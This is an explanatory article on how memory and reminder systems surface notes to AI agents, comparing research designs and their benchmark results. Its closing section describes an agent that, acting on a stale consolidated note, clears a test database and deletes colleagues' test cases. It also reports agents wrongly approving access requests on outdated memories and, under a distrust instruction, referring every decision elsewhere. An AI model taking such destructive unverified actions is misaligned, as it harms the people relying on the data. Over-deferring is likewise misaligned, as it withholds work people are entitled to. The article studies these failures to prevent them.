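A fork has the main agent's full context without anyone having to decide what to send it. It can also share the main agent's prompt cache, as Claude Code's note extractor did. According to *Memory Hierarchy*, the extractor inherited all the main agent's tool descriptions to keep the beginning of its prompt identical, and the harness blocked forbidden tools only when the extractor tried to call them. Overstreet's forks receive a shorter list of tools, which would lose the cache on a service that puts tool descriptions at the start of the prompt.

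A separate small model costs less per token but cannot read that cache. Suppose that the conversation has reached 200,000 tokens and the observer makes eight model calls to search and read notes. The fork reads the cache at the price quoted earlier for Claude Fable 5.2. The small model, with invented prices, charges $1 per million tokens for new input and $0.10 for cached input. Ignoring the short texts that the observer adds itself, the input costs are:

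| Observer | What it reads | Cost of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | All 200,000 tokens | $0.32 |
| Small separate model | All 200,000 tokens | $0.34 |
| Small separate model | The last 5,000 tokens | Under $0.01 |

On these assumptions, the small model saves money only if it reads much less than the main agent. It could read less by keeping notes on earlier parts of the conversation, as Letta's observer does, but it might then lack the detail that makes a memory relevant. The fork also writes its own text at the main model's higher price.

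The other advantage of a separate model is its independence. A fork is the same model with the same history, including the reasoning that led the main agent to blame the query, so it may well blame the query too. A different model that receives only the tool outputs is less likely to repeat the mistake, although a weaker one may miss the connection. None of these builders has compared a fork with a separate model on the same tasks.

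Independence can also cause confusion. When Cameron connected Claude Code to another Letta agent, called Herald, Claude repeatedly wrote that it was not Herald, while Herald kept posting to Bluesky in the background.

### Reusing the previous search

An assistant that listens to a live conversation has no tool-call boundaries and little time. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows meetings, lectures and everyday conversations and offers help without being asked. The target for memory access is at most one second.

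PASK always keeps a short profile of the user in the prompt. It stores older events in a tree, with broad topics near the top and individual memories at the ends of the branches. Searching the whole tree at each step would take too long. The system therefore starts from *v*ₜ₋₁, the node it found at the previous step, and searches only the memories below it:

*I*ₜ = Search( memories below *v*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ )

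Here *q*ₜ is the current query, built from the latest input, the session so far, the names mentioned and the time. PASK also returns the topic label of *v*ₜ₋₁ immediately. This saves time while the conversation stays on one topic, but after a change of topic, PASK searches the wrong branch first. A coding agent built this way would also search the wrong branch first for the note about the nightly wipe, because its current node would probably be the report's query, while the note would be under server maintenance.

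PASK's model, IntentFlow, first decides whether to offer help. Xie and colleagues tested this decision on transcripts of 100 real sessions with 3,936 turns. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on turns where help was needed and the accuracy on turns where it was not.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Average time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 84.2% | 1.3–1.5 s |
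| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 3.2–4.4 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (IntentFlow before training) | 58.9% | 1.0–1.3 s |

The untrained model was slightly faster than IntentFlow in Xie and colleagues' measurements, although they call IntentFlow consistently the fastest. They timed the model's response, not memory access, so the results do not show whether retrieval meets its one-second limit.

IntentFlow also lost less accuracy than Gemini 3 Flash in long sessions. Its accuracy fell from 86.1% at the start to 81.8% after nearly 60 turns, while Gemini's fell from 85.6% to 70.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that PASK's memory may explain the difference, but IntentFlow was also trained for this task and Gemini was not, so the effects of memory and training can't be separated. They also did not compare results with and without asynchronous retrieval. For long-term memory, they give selected examples but no score.

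### Threads that share internal state

In all of these designs, the memory process communicates with the main agent through text, and the main model has to process that text before using it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) removes this step. Its framework, AsyncLLM, runs several threads of the same model at once. Each thread writes to its own block of internal state, which includes the keys and values described earlier, and can read the other threads' blocks while they are still growing.

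The difficulty is that a token's key normally depends on its position, and the same block can come first in one thread's view and last in another's. Many models encode a position by rotating the token's vectors by a corresponding angle. If *ρ*(*x*, *n*) is the vector *x* rotated for position *n*, then

⟨ *ρ*(*q*, *i*), *ρ*(*k*, *j*) ⟩ = ⟨ *ρ*(*q*, *i* − *j*), *k* ⟩

The positions of a query vector and a key affect their match only through the distance between them. AsyncLLM can therefore leave all stored keys unchanged and rotate only the query vector of the token it is processing. Two threads can then read the same blocks in different orders without recomputing them.

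Some newer models also have layers that compress everything so far into a single matrix *S*. AsyncLLM summarises the effect of each block on this matrix as *S* → *S*·*A* + *B*. To place block *R* after block *L*, it applies the two in turn:

*S*_LR = (*S*₀·*A*_L + *B*_L)·*A*_R + *B*_R

A memory thread could use this to place a note in its own block while the main thread is still reasoning about the zero rows, without waiting for a tool-call boundary. Yakushev and colleagues tested AsyncLLM on corrections that arrive while the model is reasoning, live video, the computer game *Doom* and system log monitoring, but not on memory retrieval.

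The log experiment most resembles a memory process that has to interrupt the agent in time. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an agent that read each log to the end before answering solved 21 of 34 problems. The asynchronous agent solved 19 and answered after 55% of the log on average. An ordinary agent that could also answer early solved 16 after 59%. With so few problems, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

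Shared state requires all threads to use the same model, so the memory thread cannot use a smaller or separately trained one. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's text interface.

### The nightly wipe as a test

PASK and AsyncLLM have controlled measurements, but not of whether surfaced memories help an agent. The designs that do surface memories for coding agents have no such measurements, and what is known about them comes from their builders or from people who read the code. The table shows how soon each could deliver the note about the wipe after the test returns zero rows, assuming that the search finds it:

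| Design | Earliest arrival | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's ambient memory | With the next tool output | Its builder |
| 3fz's racing retriever | With the next tool output, or the one after | Kellogg |
| Claude Code's selector | With the user's next message | Outside readings of the code |
| Claude Subconscious | With the user's next message | Its builder |
| Overstreet's forks | In the turn after next | Published code |

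All of these designs assume that the agent's recent activity is a good basis for searching memory. The zero rows are a better clue than the user's request, but the agent then mostly reads and edits the database query, so a search based on those steps will tend to return notes about queries. The further the agent follows its mistaken idea, the less its activity resembles the note it needs. An observer could recognise the pattern, but only if it questions the agent's explanation instead of building on it.

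The designs that insert only a short text also assume that a hint is enough. "Nightly job wipes the test database" would probably change the agent's mind about the query, but it does not name the script for loading the data, so the agent might still take the old shortcut. Kellogg's file paths help if the agent opens the file. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, a plain statement of a preference often worked where the original passage had not, which supports using short memories. But each of their statements was a complete sentence, and a snippet cut around the best-matching word may not be one.

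Finally, a memory that arrives late must still be useful. If the note arrives one action late, the agent has only opened the query file. If it arrives with the user's next message, the agent may have rewritten a correct query, adjusted other tests to match and reported success. It would then have to recognise that its finished work was wrong and undo it, which is harder than avoiding the mistake. In a related experiment, Yakushev and colleagues gave a model a missing detail partway through a mathematics problem, and accuracy was lower the later the detail arrived. Accuracy fell somewhat faster with delay when the model was given corrected images, partly because it had sometimes already answered.

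## Deciding when to remind the agent and when to stay silent

Kellogg's harness adds three snippets to every tool output, whether or not the agent needs them. Each snippet takes up space in the context window, and an irrelevant one can distract an agent that was doing well. A memory model could instead add a reminder only at steps where it judges that one would help. Meta AI published a system of this kind in July 2026, with controlled tests on tasks that take many steps.

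### Behavioural state decay

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the system in *Remember When It Matters* to counter behavioural state decay, in which a fact gradually loses influence during a long task. For example, an agent may note a requirement early and break it later while fixing an unrelated bug. It may see a command fail and then try a nearly identical one, or diagnose an error and later treat the same error as new. Wu and colleagues also use the term for cases in which the information has dropped out of the context window.

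The system tracks what the agent has learned in the current task, not in earlier sessions. In the version of the invented example that fits this system, the agent comes across the nightly wipe schedule at step 12 and runs the failing test at step 300.

### The memory bank and its two phases

Meta's memory model maintains a store with three parts, *B*ₜ = (*s*ₜ, *K*ₜ, *P*ₜ):

- The status *s*ₜ is the memory model's private view of progress, open problems and risks. The main agent never sees it.
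- The knowledge entries *K*ₜ hold facts that should stay true during the task, such as requirements, file paths and settings.
- The procedural entries *P*ₜ record what the agent tried and what happened, including failed commands, successful fixes and explanations it has ruled out.

The memory model runs at the first step and then at a fixed interval, which was every step in the experiments. It reads the task description *x*, the bank and a window *w*ₜ of the eight most recent messages. It then works in two phases:

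*B*ₜ ~ *π*_edit( · | *x*, *w*ₜ, *B*ₜ₋₁ )

*i*ₜ ~ *π*_intervene( · | *x*, *w*ₜ, *B*ₜ )

The sign ~ means that the model generates the left side from the inputs on the right. In the first phase, the model edits the old bank *B*ₜ₋₁ through four kinds of call. *memory_update_status* changes the private status, *memory_save_knowledge* and *memory_save_procedural* add entries, and *memory_delete* removes an entry by its identifier. The harness executes the calls in order, and if there are none, the bank stays the same. Because the model cannot rewrite the whole bank, it is less likely to lose a detail than a consolidator that merges notes freely.

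In the second phase, the model reads the updated bank and produces *i*ₜ, which is either a short reminder or nothing. Wu and colleagues treat silence as an action. The model should issue a reminder only if a stored item is likely to affect the agent's next decision. It should not give general advice, repeat what the agent can already see or take over the planning. The harness adds each reminder only to the main agent's next call, so old reminders do not accumulate in the context.

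At step 12, the memory model could save the wipe schedule as a knowledge entry. It would then stay silent for almost 300 steps and bring up the entry when the test returns zero rows. The reminder could arrive before the agent chooses its next action, which is earlier than with most tools that surface memories for coding agents. The main agent presumably has to wait, because the memory model needs the newest tool output.

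### The customer with Gold status

One of the two benchmarks, τ²-Bench, consists of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow company rules. In one airline conversation, the customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records the agent looked up listed a Regular member. Without the memory model, the agent issued compensation based on the customer's claim. With it, the agent received a reminder to rely on the verified records.

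The bank might have looked like this just before the decision (the wording is invented):

| Part of the bank | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status, private | Customer wants compensation. Claimed status conflicts with the records. |
| Knowledge | The records list the customer as a Regular member. |
| Procedural | Looked up the customer's profile successfully. |

The agent doesn't need a reminder about the conflict while it is still collecting booking details, but it does once it is about to pay. Wu and colleagues found that successful reminders often came right before a tool call that changes something, such as a refund or a new booking. In another airline case, a reminder stopped the agent from changing a basic-economy ticket, which the rules forbid.

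In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the other benchmark, the agent works on a command line, and the useful reminders were mostly about debugging. In one task, after the agent had repeatedly failed to edit a file, the memory model brought up a workaround that suited that system. Occasionally, the memory model's reminders were unhelpful because they presented a guess with too much confidence, repeated something the agent already knew, or raised a doubt that led to unnecessary checking.

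### Results by model and domain

Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory model in all of these runs. The numbers of tasks follow from the published percentages:

| Benchmark | Main agent | Alone | With memory model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 32 (37.6%) | 39 (45.9%) | +7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 37 (43.5%) | 39 (45.9%) | +2 |
| τ²-Bench, airline (50) | Sonnet 4.5 | 34 (68.0%) | 39 (78.0%) | +5 |
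| τ²-Bench, retail (114) | Sonnet 4.5 | 56 (49.1%) | 67 (58.8%) | +11 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (114) | Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (55.3%) | 66 (57.9%) | +3 |
| τ²-Bench, airline (50) | Opus 4.6 | 38 (76.0%) | 38 (76.0%) | 0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (114) | Opus 4.6 | 74 (64.9%) | 79 (69.3%) | +5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (114) | Opus 4.6 | 72 (63.2%) | 74 (64.9%) | +2 |

Sonnet 4.5 improved in every row and solved 26 more tasks out of 363, so the memory model probably helps it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once. The published totals for Terminal-Bench show a net gain of seven tasks, which could mean that the agent solved seven new tasks and lost none, or that it solved twelve new tasks and lost five. If the memory model had no effect, a result as lopsided as the first would occur about once in 64 comparisons, and one as lopsided as the second about once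 in seven.

Opus 4.6 solved nine more tasks out of 363. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory does more than just compensate for a weak main agent, but a nine-task difference in a single set of runs is weak evidence for that.

### Removing one part at a time

Wu and colleagues then tested variants of the system on τ²-Bench with Sonnet 4.5 as the main agent. One variant put the whole bank in the prompt at every step, and another had to send a reminder at every step. A third kept the reminders but had no bank, so the memory model saw only the task and the latest messages. They also tested Mem0, with ten results per search.

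| Variant | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All 278 tasks | Average of the domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 (55.0%) | 57.5% |
| Full system | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 (61.2%) | 64.3% |
| Whole bank in the prompt | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 (58.6%) | 61.5% |
| Reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 (61.5%) | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a bank | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 (60.8%) | 61.0% |
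| Mem0 | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 (60.8%) | 62.1% |

The full system solved 65 retail tasks here but 67 in the main results, while its airline and telecom figures are the same in both. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If it comes from a repeated run, the same design's score can vary by two tasks in one domain.

That is more than the difference between the full system and its closest rivals. Across all 278 tasks, the variant with constant reminders solved one more task than the full system, and Mem0 solved one fewer. Wu and colleagues base their case for silence on the last column, which weights each domain equally, so one airline task counts as much as 2.3 retail tasks. The variant with constant reminders solved two more tasks than the full system in each of the other domains but three fewer in airline, so the advantage of staying silent depends on those three airline tasks.

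The evidence against showing the agent everything is a little stronger. The agent solved seven fewer tasks with the whole memory bank in its prompt than with selected reminders. This result is consistent with Feng and colleagues' results with short restatements of facts.

Without a bank, the system did worse on airline tasks than an agent with no memory, but it had by far the best telecom result. Recent messages may be enough for troubleshooting a phone line, whereas an airline decision often depends on a fact from much earlier in the conversation. The Gold-status case fits this explanation. A memory model without a bank would have only the customer's claim if the lookup was more than eight messages back.

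### A stronger model at every step

In the runs with Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, Opus 4.6, commented on the agent's work, so some of the gain may come from Opus's better judgement and not from anything it remembered. The variant without a bank, in which Opus saw only the last eight messages, suggests that this effect is large. Across τ²-Bench as a whole, this variant solved 16 more tasks than Sonnet alone, compared with 17 more for the full system.

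When Opus 4.6 fills both roles, the two models are equally strong, and the gain shrinks to two tasks on Terminal-Bench and seven on τ²-Bench. The main agent still has a second model call checking its work at every step, so isolating the effect of memory would require a comparison with an Opus reviewer that has no memory bank. Wu and colleagues tested the variants only with Sonnet as the main agent.

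In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's system with five different models, each time using the same model as both the main agent and the memory model. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent carries out planned actions at the right time, the system did much better than no memory with all five. On ProactiveBench, where the agent watches a user's activity and may offer help, it did better with four and worse with Claude Haiku 4.5. The design can therefore help even when the main agent isn't the weaker model. But neither benchmark resembles a long programming task, and on ProactiveBench the memory systems apparently also used a different prompt for deciding whether to speak.

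Calling the memory model at every step is expensive too. A developer who can afford to call Opus 4.6 at each step could also use it as the main agent. Opus alone solved 184 of the τ²-Bench tasks, while Sonnet with Opus as its memory model solved 172. On Terminal-Bench, Opus alone solved 37 tasks and Sonnet with Opus solved 39. Memory model calls should cost less than main agent calls because the memory model reads only a few messages and the memory bank, but Wu and colleagues report neither costs nor delays.

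The researchers also do not report how often the memory model stayed silent. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, they see the uneven gains across domains as a sign that the memory model intervenes at different rates in different tasks. Readers cannot check this without a count of the silent steps.

### Advisors that wait for a question

A stronger model can also help without looking at every step. In Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the main agent decides when to ask for advice. Anthropic's server then sends the full conversation to an advisor model at least as capable as the main agent, which replies with a plan or a correction. Unlike Meta's memory model, the advisor may give any kind of guidance and keeps no record between calls. Anthropic suggests about two or three calls per coding task.

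Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. Anthropic averaged these scores over five trials and also averaged five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The advised agent also had a special system prompt, which weakens the comparison.

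The main agent may fail to consult the advisor when it should, just as it may fail to search its memory. Anthropic therefore tested a short message, shown before the agent's second step, reminding it that it had not yet consulted the advisor. Success rose by about 7 points with Haiku as the main agent, did not measurably change with Sonnet and fell slightly with Opus. On tasks where the agent would normally have first consulted the advisor at step 7 or later, the early reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the advisor had too little information and the early call replaced a better one.

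### Training a smaller memory model

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory model to avoid calling a frontier model at each step. The main agent, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, stayed frozen. They used SETA, a collection of command-line tasks with automated checks.

In the first stage, the small model imitated the edits and reminders of a prompted memory model, including its decisions to stay silent. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. A task gives a single reward after many memory calls, which makes it hard to tell which reminder helped, so the researchers focused this training on steps they had identified as likely to affect the outcome by analyzing earlier runs.

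| Memory model | Average reward on SETA | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 0.693 | 54 |
| After imitation | 0.720 | 58 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.734 | 58 |

The untrained memory model made the agent slightly worse, as CoMem's untrained summariser did. Training turned this loss into a small gain, but the second stage raised only the average reward, not the number of solved tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which was not part of the training, the main agent solved 32 of 85 tasks alone and 35 with the trained memory model. Wu and colleagues give no Terminal-Bench result for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the training. They describe the experiment as an early exploration, and differences of two or three tasks are too small to support a stronger claim.

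*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with larger differences. A small advisor model comments on another model's first attempt, which that model then revises. GPT-4.1 mini solved 64.8% of a set of tax problems alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained advisor also raised the newer GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test had only 25 problems.

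In a second experiment, the advisor commented on every fifth step of a coding agent to make it faster. The untrained advisor cut the average number of steps from 19.1 to 13.7, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the agent needed 14.4 steps and again solved 61.2%. An agent may follow bad advice as readily as good advice, so adding a weak memory model can hurt its performance.

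### Fixed rules with a limit on repetition

Ordinary code can also decide when to remind the agent. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose harness checks for eight situations after each round of tool calls:

- A tool failed and the agent has not tried again.
- The agent has read files five or more times in a row.
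- The agent repeats a tool call that the user refused.
- The agent wants to finish although its to-do list has open items.
- The agent continues although every item is done.
- The user approved a plan and the agent has not started on it.
- A subagent returned results that the agent has not used.
- The agent ended with an empty message.

The harness has a prepared message for each situation. After a failed edit, for instance, it sends a message that the file has changed and that the agent should read it again before retrying. Bui found that such specific messages worked much better than a general request to try again.

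The harness also limits how often it repeats each reminder. It sends the one about open to-do items at most twice, the one about errors at most three times, and some others only once, then accepts the agent's decision. In early versions without these limits, some reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them. Bui also had more success when the reminders looked like messages from the user than when they looked like system instructions.

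These are a developer's observations, without published measurements. The rules need no extra model call, but they respond to patterns in the agent's behaviour and not to the content of its work. In the invented example, the agent might read five files looking for a mistake in the query. The harness would then urge it to stop reading, but the prepared message could not mention the nightly wipe. A harness could combine the two approaches by calling a memory model only when a rule detects trouble. Wu and colleagues mention failed tests and repeated commands as possible triggers but did not evaluate them.

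### MemoProAgent: evidence worth an interruption

An assistant in smart glasses must be more selective about reminders, because each unnecessary one interrupts a person. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this situation in *MemoProAgent*. The assistant watches short videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and has a written history of about a year of the wearer's life, roughly 618,000 tokens long. Only about 0.19% of the history is relevant to a given video. In one example, the wearer looks at caffeine pills, and the history mentions that such pills recently kept the wearer awake.

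A video counts as a success only if the assistant speaks exactly once, at the right time and with the right content. To find out what makes this hard, Zeng and colleagues varied the memory and the timing separately on 150 videos. They either gave GPT-5.3-Chat the relevant memory or let the system search for it. They also either supplied the memory only during the right interval or left the timing to the model:

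| Memory | Supplied at the right time | Model chooses the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory given | 96.0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary search | 15.3% | 8.0% |

The first figure mainly shows that the model can phrase a reminder, because the sudden appearance of a memory signals when to speak. When the correct memory was always in view, the model spoke at the wrong moment or more than once in most of the videos. Finding the right memory and choosing when to mention it are separate problems, and a reminder system has to solve both.

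Zeng and colleagues' own system, MemoProAgent, makes a decision every two seconds in the main setup:

1. The model names the object the wearer is dealing with.
2. The system searches a graph of past events and lasting facts for that object.
3. A separate model call, the gate, reads the results and returns either one fact or nothing.
4. The model reads this fact and a list of its earlier reminders, then speaks or stays silent.

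With Qwen3.8-27B, this raised the success rate from 7.0% with ordinary search to 37.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct silence as much as a correct reminder raised it to 42.4%. The trained model gave a good reminder at the right time about as often as before, in 54% of videos. It improved because it spoke more than once in only 13.5% of videos, down from 22.3%.

The researchers also removed the relevant memory from 150 histories, so the assistant should have stayed silent in every case. With ordinary search, it spoke in 116 cases. MemoProAgent spoke in 23 before training and 21 after.

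The gate is instructed to return any unresolved problem, preference or precaution that concerns the object in view, and to return nothing only if there is none. This is a less demanding test than the one Zeng and colleagues describe, in which the gate judges whether a memory justifies an interruption. The strict preference for silence is in the instructions for the model that speaks.

In a test on 150 videos, removing the gate lowered the number of successes from 56 to 36, and hiding the assistant's earlier reminders from the gate lowered it to 12. Any harness that surfaces memories could keep a list of what it has already said without a second model.

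The histories are synthetic, each video has only one right moment, and Zeng and colleagues did not measure delays. For a coding agent, the object in view might be a file or a database. The gate should let the note about the nightly wipe through when the agent is looking at the test database, but reject it as belonging to something else when the agent is looking at the report's query.

### Pro-Memory: intentions that wait for their conditions

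Some memories are about things to do later. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved. A discussion of revisions is relevant to that request, but it is not yet time to act. Bei and colleagues built Pro-Memory to separate the two judgements. It stores each pending intention as a record:

*m* = ⟨ id, *g*, *c*, *ω*, *P* ⟩

Here *g* is the goal, *c* is the condition, if any, for acting on it, and *ω* indicates whether the intention applies once or repeatedly. *P* lists the observations that support the intention. When something new happens, the model rereads this evidence and decides whether to act, wait, query for a missing fact such as the time, mark the intention as satisfied, or mark it as withdrawn. The harness deletes a one-time intention as soon as the agent has carried out the action, so a later cue cannot trigger it again.

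In one test of Pro-Memory, the agent was supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two other memory systems proposed the call too early because the subject had come up in the conversation. After the user cancelled the call, one of them proposed it again, while Pro-Memory had removed the intention and stayed silent.

PM-Bench simulates seven days in 80 steps. The published rates correspond to 81 planned actions, and each cell in this table gives the number of actions carried out on time, followed by the number of unnecessary ones:

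| Model in all roles | No memory | Meta's system | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 / 18 | 52 / 7 | 57 / 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 / 46 | 46 / 13 | 52 / 6 |
| GPT-4o | 32 / 19 | 47 / 7 | 48 / 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37 / 23 | 51 / 13 | 56 / 8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27 / 18 | 48 / 3 | 47 / 4 |

Both systems made the agents more reliable and more restrained. The comparison with ordinary retrieval is better evidence for selective reminders than Meta's ablations. With Haiku, ordinary retrieval and Meta's system each led to 46 actions on time, but retrieval led to 60 unnecessary actions, compared with 13 for Meta's system. Pro-Memory used fewer tokens than Meta's system, about 1.6 million compared with 2.1 million with Sonnet, and 1.1 million compared with 2.1 million with Haiku.

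Pro-Memory's lead over Meta's system is less secure. With Sonnet and Haiku, it also learned after each simulated day from evaluator feedback that the other systems did not receive. In repeated runs on three models, its average lead over the strongest competitor on PM-Bench was 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 without it, using a score that combines missed and unnecessary actions. Keeping intentions pending from one event to the next, the central idea of the design, added only about 2 points. With Haiku, linking each intention to its evidence added 8.5 points, and unnecessary actions more than doubled without these links.

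On ProactiveBench, a trained judge model decides whether the user would have welcomed each offer of help. The test covers 233 events from programming and writing sessions. With Sonnet, Pro-Memory missed 6% of the opportunities to help, compared with 25% for Meta's system, but the judge rejected 39% of its offers, compared with 41% for Meta's system. Across the five models, the judge rejected between 32% and 44% of Pro-Memory's offers. Most of Pro-Memory's advantage on this benchmark comes from missing fewer opportunities rather than from making fewer unwanted offers. With Haiku, Meta's system stayed silent too often, missing 71% of the opportunities, compared with 52% for Haiku without any memory.

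Pro-Memory would have nothing to keep pending for the nightly wipe, because the note states a fact rather than an intention. The note's writer could rewrite it as an intention, such as reloading the data whenever the test database is empty. The zero rows would then be a cue to act, but only because the writer had foreseen that situation.

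## Wrong, outdated and planted memories

When a second model writes or selects memories, the main agent usually gets a short statement without the evidence behind it. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, agents often acted on a plain sentence after ignoring the passage it came from. This helps if the sentence is true, but an agent may act just as readily on a false one. An agent that took its own notes earlier in the session can often still see the test output behind them, but it can't check a statement retrieved from a memory store unless the harness also provides the source.

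### From a guess to a deleted database

In a variant of the invented example, the agent sees that a job empties the test database every night and guesses that nobody would mind if it emptied the database itself.

| Date | Event | Text in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A background writer records the guess | "Nightly job wipes the test database, so it is probably safe to clear" |
| 10 March | A consolidator shortens the note | "The test database is safe to clear" |
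| 2 April | The team switches off the job and starts keeping hand-made test cases in the database | Unchanged |
| 20 April | Leftover rows make a test fail, and a memory model surfaces the note | Unchanged |

The agent then clears the database and deletes its colleagues' test cases. Each component did roughly what its designer intended, but the memory store no longer contains the observation behind the guess or the doubt about it. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that a stale memory does more damage when an agent acts on it than when the agent uses it to answer a question. Unlike a wrong answer, which is only text, a deletion or a payment may be irreversible.

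### Outdated facts

Many memory systems date their entries and replace an old entry when a newer statement contradicts it. This works only if the correction reaches the store. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave Mem0 and LangMem conversations that mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. By the time an agent had to decide on 16 access requests from her, she had only viewing rights. When the conversation also mentioned this change, both products updated the entry and the agent wrongly approved none of the requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both kept the old entry, and the agent wrongly approved 11 requests with Mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

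Some changes never come up in conversation. In an example from *When Nothing Announces the Change*, a phone number in a database is reassigned to a different person without any message or log entry. The agent can find out only by checking the live system when it reads the memory. Since it cannot check every memory, it needs a way to choose which ones to check.

*ERRAND* (2026) offers a formula for how suspicion should grow with time. It breaks each memory into facts that the agent can check separately, such as whether a file path exists. Let *λ* be the rate at which a fact stops being true, *μ* the rate at which it becomes true again, and *q*(*t*) the probability that it is false at time *t*. Without new evidence,

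*q*(*t* + *Δ*) = *q*∞ + [*q*(*t*) − *q*∞]·e^(−*κΔ*)

where *κ* = *λ* + *μ* and *q*∞ = *λ*/*κ*. Suppose both rates are 0.01 per day and the agent has just confirmed the fact, so *q* = 0. The probability that the fact is false rises to 7% after a week, 23% after 30 days and 42% after 90 days, and levels off at 50%. The agent can use these values to decide where to spend a limited number of rechecks. The weak point is the rates, because a project rarely has data on how often its database policy changes.

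Whether a memory needs checking depends on the action as well as the memory's age. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) has the agent verify a memory before acting on it, using checks that differ in effort and reliability, and lets the agent decline to act. In the example, looking at the rows in the database would take one query, which is worth doing before a deletion even if the note is only a day old.

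Agents do not choose well on their own which memories to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories and let them open the source records of two before making a business decision. One memory warned against repeating a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning, and an agent that checked the memory's source would see that record. The main run used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

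The agents checked the warning in only about a fifth of episodes. When the warning was out of date, they followed it in 116 of 150 episodes. Nakayashiki then replaced one of each agent's two choices with the record that mattered, and decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145, so the agents could evidently use the correction once they saw it. When the memory did not contain the warning, they checked its source in 67% of episodes, so they seem to have treated the stated warning as settled.

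Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory did not clearly change what agents checked. Their checks did change when a one-sentence instruction told them to prefer memories that state a limit on an option they are considering. In a related test, that instruction raised the share of correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points. These scenarios are constructed, and the size of the effect depends on the tight budget of two checks. With four checks, agents opened the right record in 88.7% of episodes. The instruction would also miss "safe to clear", because that is a permission, not a limit. For an agent with tools, a better rule might be to check any memory on which an irreversible action depends.

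### Guesses stored as facts

Kwon also tested what happens to doubt. Mem0 and LangMem turned a tentative remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement in every trial, while a store that kept the original wording preserved the doubt. Kwon then placed the false claim directly in the prompts of five models, in different wordings:

| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly approved |
|---|---|
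| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% with all five models |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% with all five models |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47% to 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% to 40% |

The 81% is apparently every request the false claim would have covered. One word of doubt made far more difference than the stated source. A consolidator that deletes "probably" to save space therefore removes the word that would have made the agent careful.

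Adding the label "unverified" afterwards helped only some models. A stronger instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the agents then referred every decision to someone else, even when the memory was right. The agents could tell good memories from bad ones only when they had a second source. With a staff directory to consult, all three models tested decided every case correctly, though the directory in Kwon's study was always accurate.

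Repeated rewriting makes the problem worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that consolidated memories became more useful at first, then less useful, and sometimes the agent ended up doing worse than with no memory. In one set of puzzle tasks, agents that could choose whether to consolidate mostly kept the original records, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate.

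A system can also check each note as it is written. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) asks a model several times whether the source supports a proposed fact, and stores the fact only if the average score exceeds a threshold. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a consolidator with a check on each update. A judge model found omissions in 8.08% of the consolidator's updates, distorted facts in 0.14% and invented facts in 0.01%. Omitting a word such as "probably" changes what a note means.

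### Links to the evidence

Another remedy is to keep a link from each memory to its source. In Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, every item *x* comes with a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from:

*π*(*x*) = ⟨ *o*(*x*), *t*(*x*), ev(*x*) ⟩

Here *o*(*x*) is the origin, such as a document, a dialogue or an inference, *t*(*x*) is the time of creation, and ev(*x*) is a pointer to the original evidence. The note about the test database would have the origin "inference", and its pointer would lead to the job's schedule, which does not mention whether anyone may clear the database by hand.

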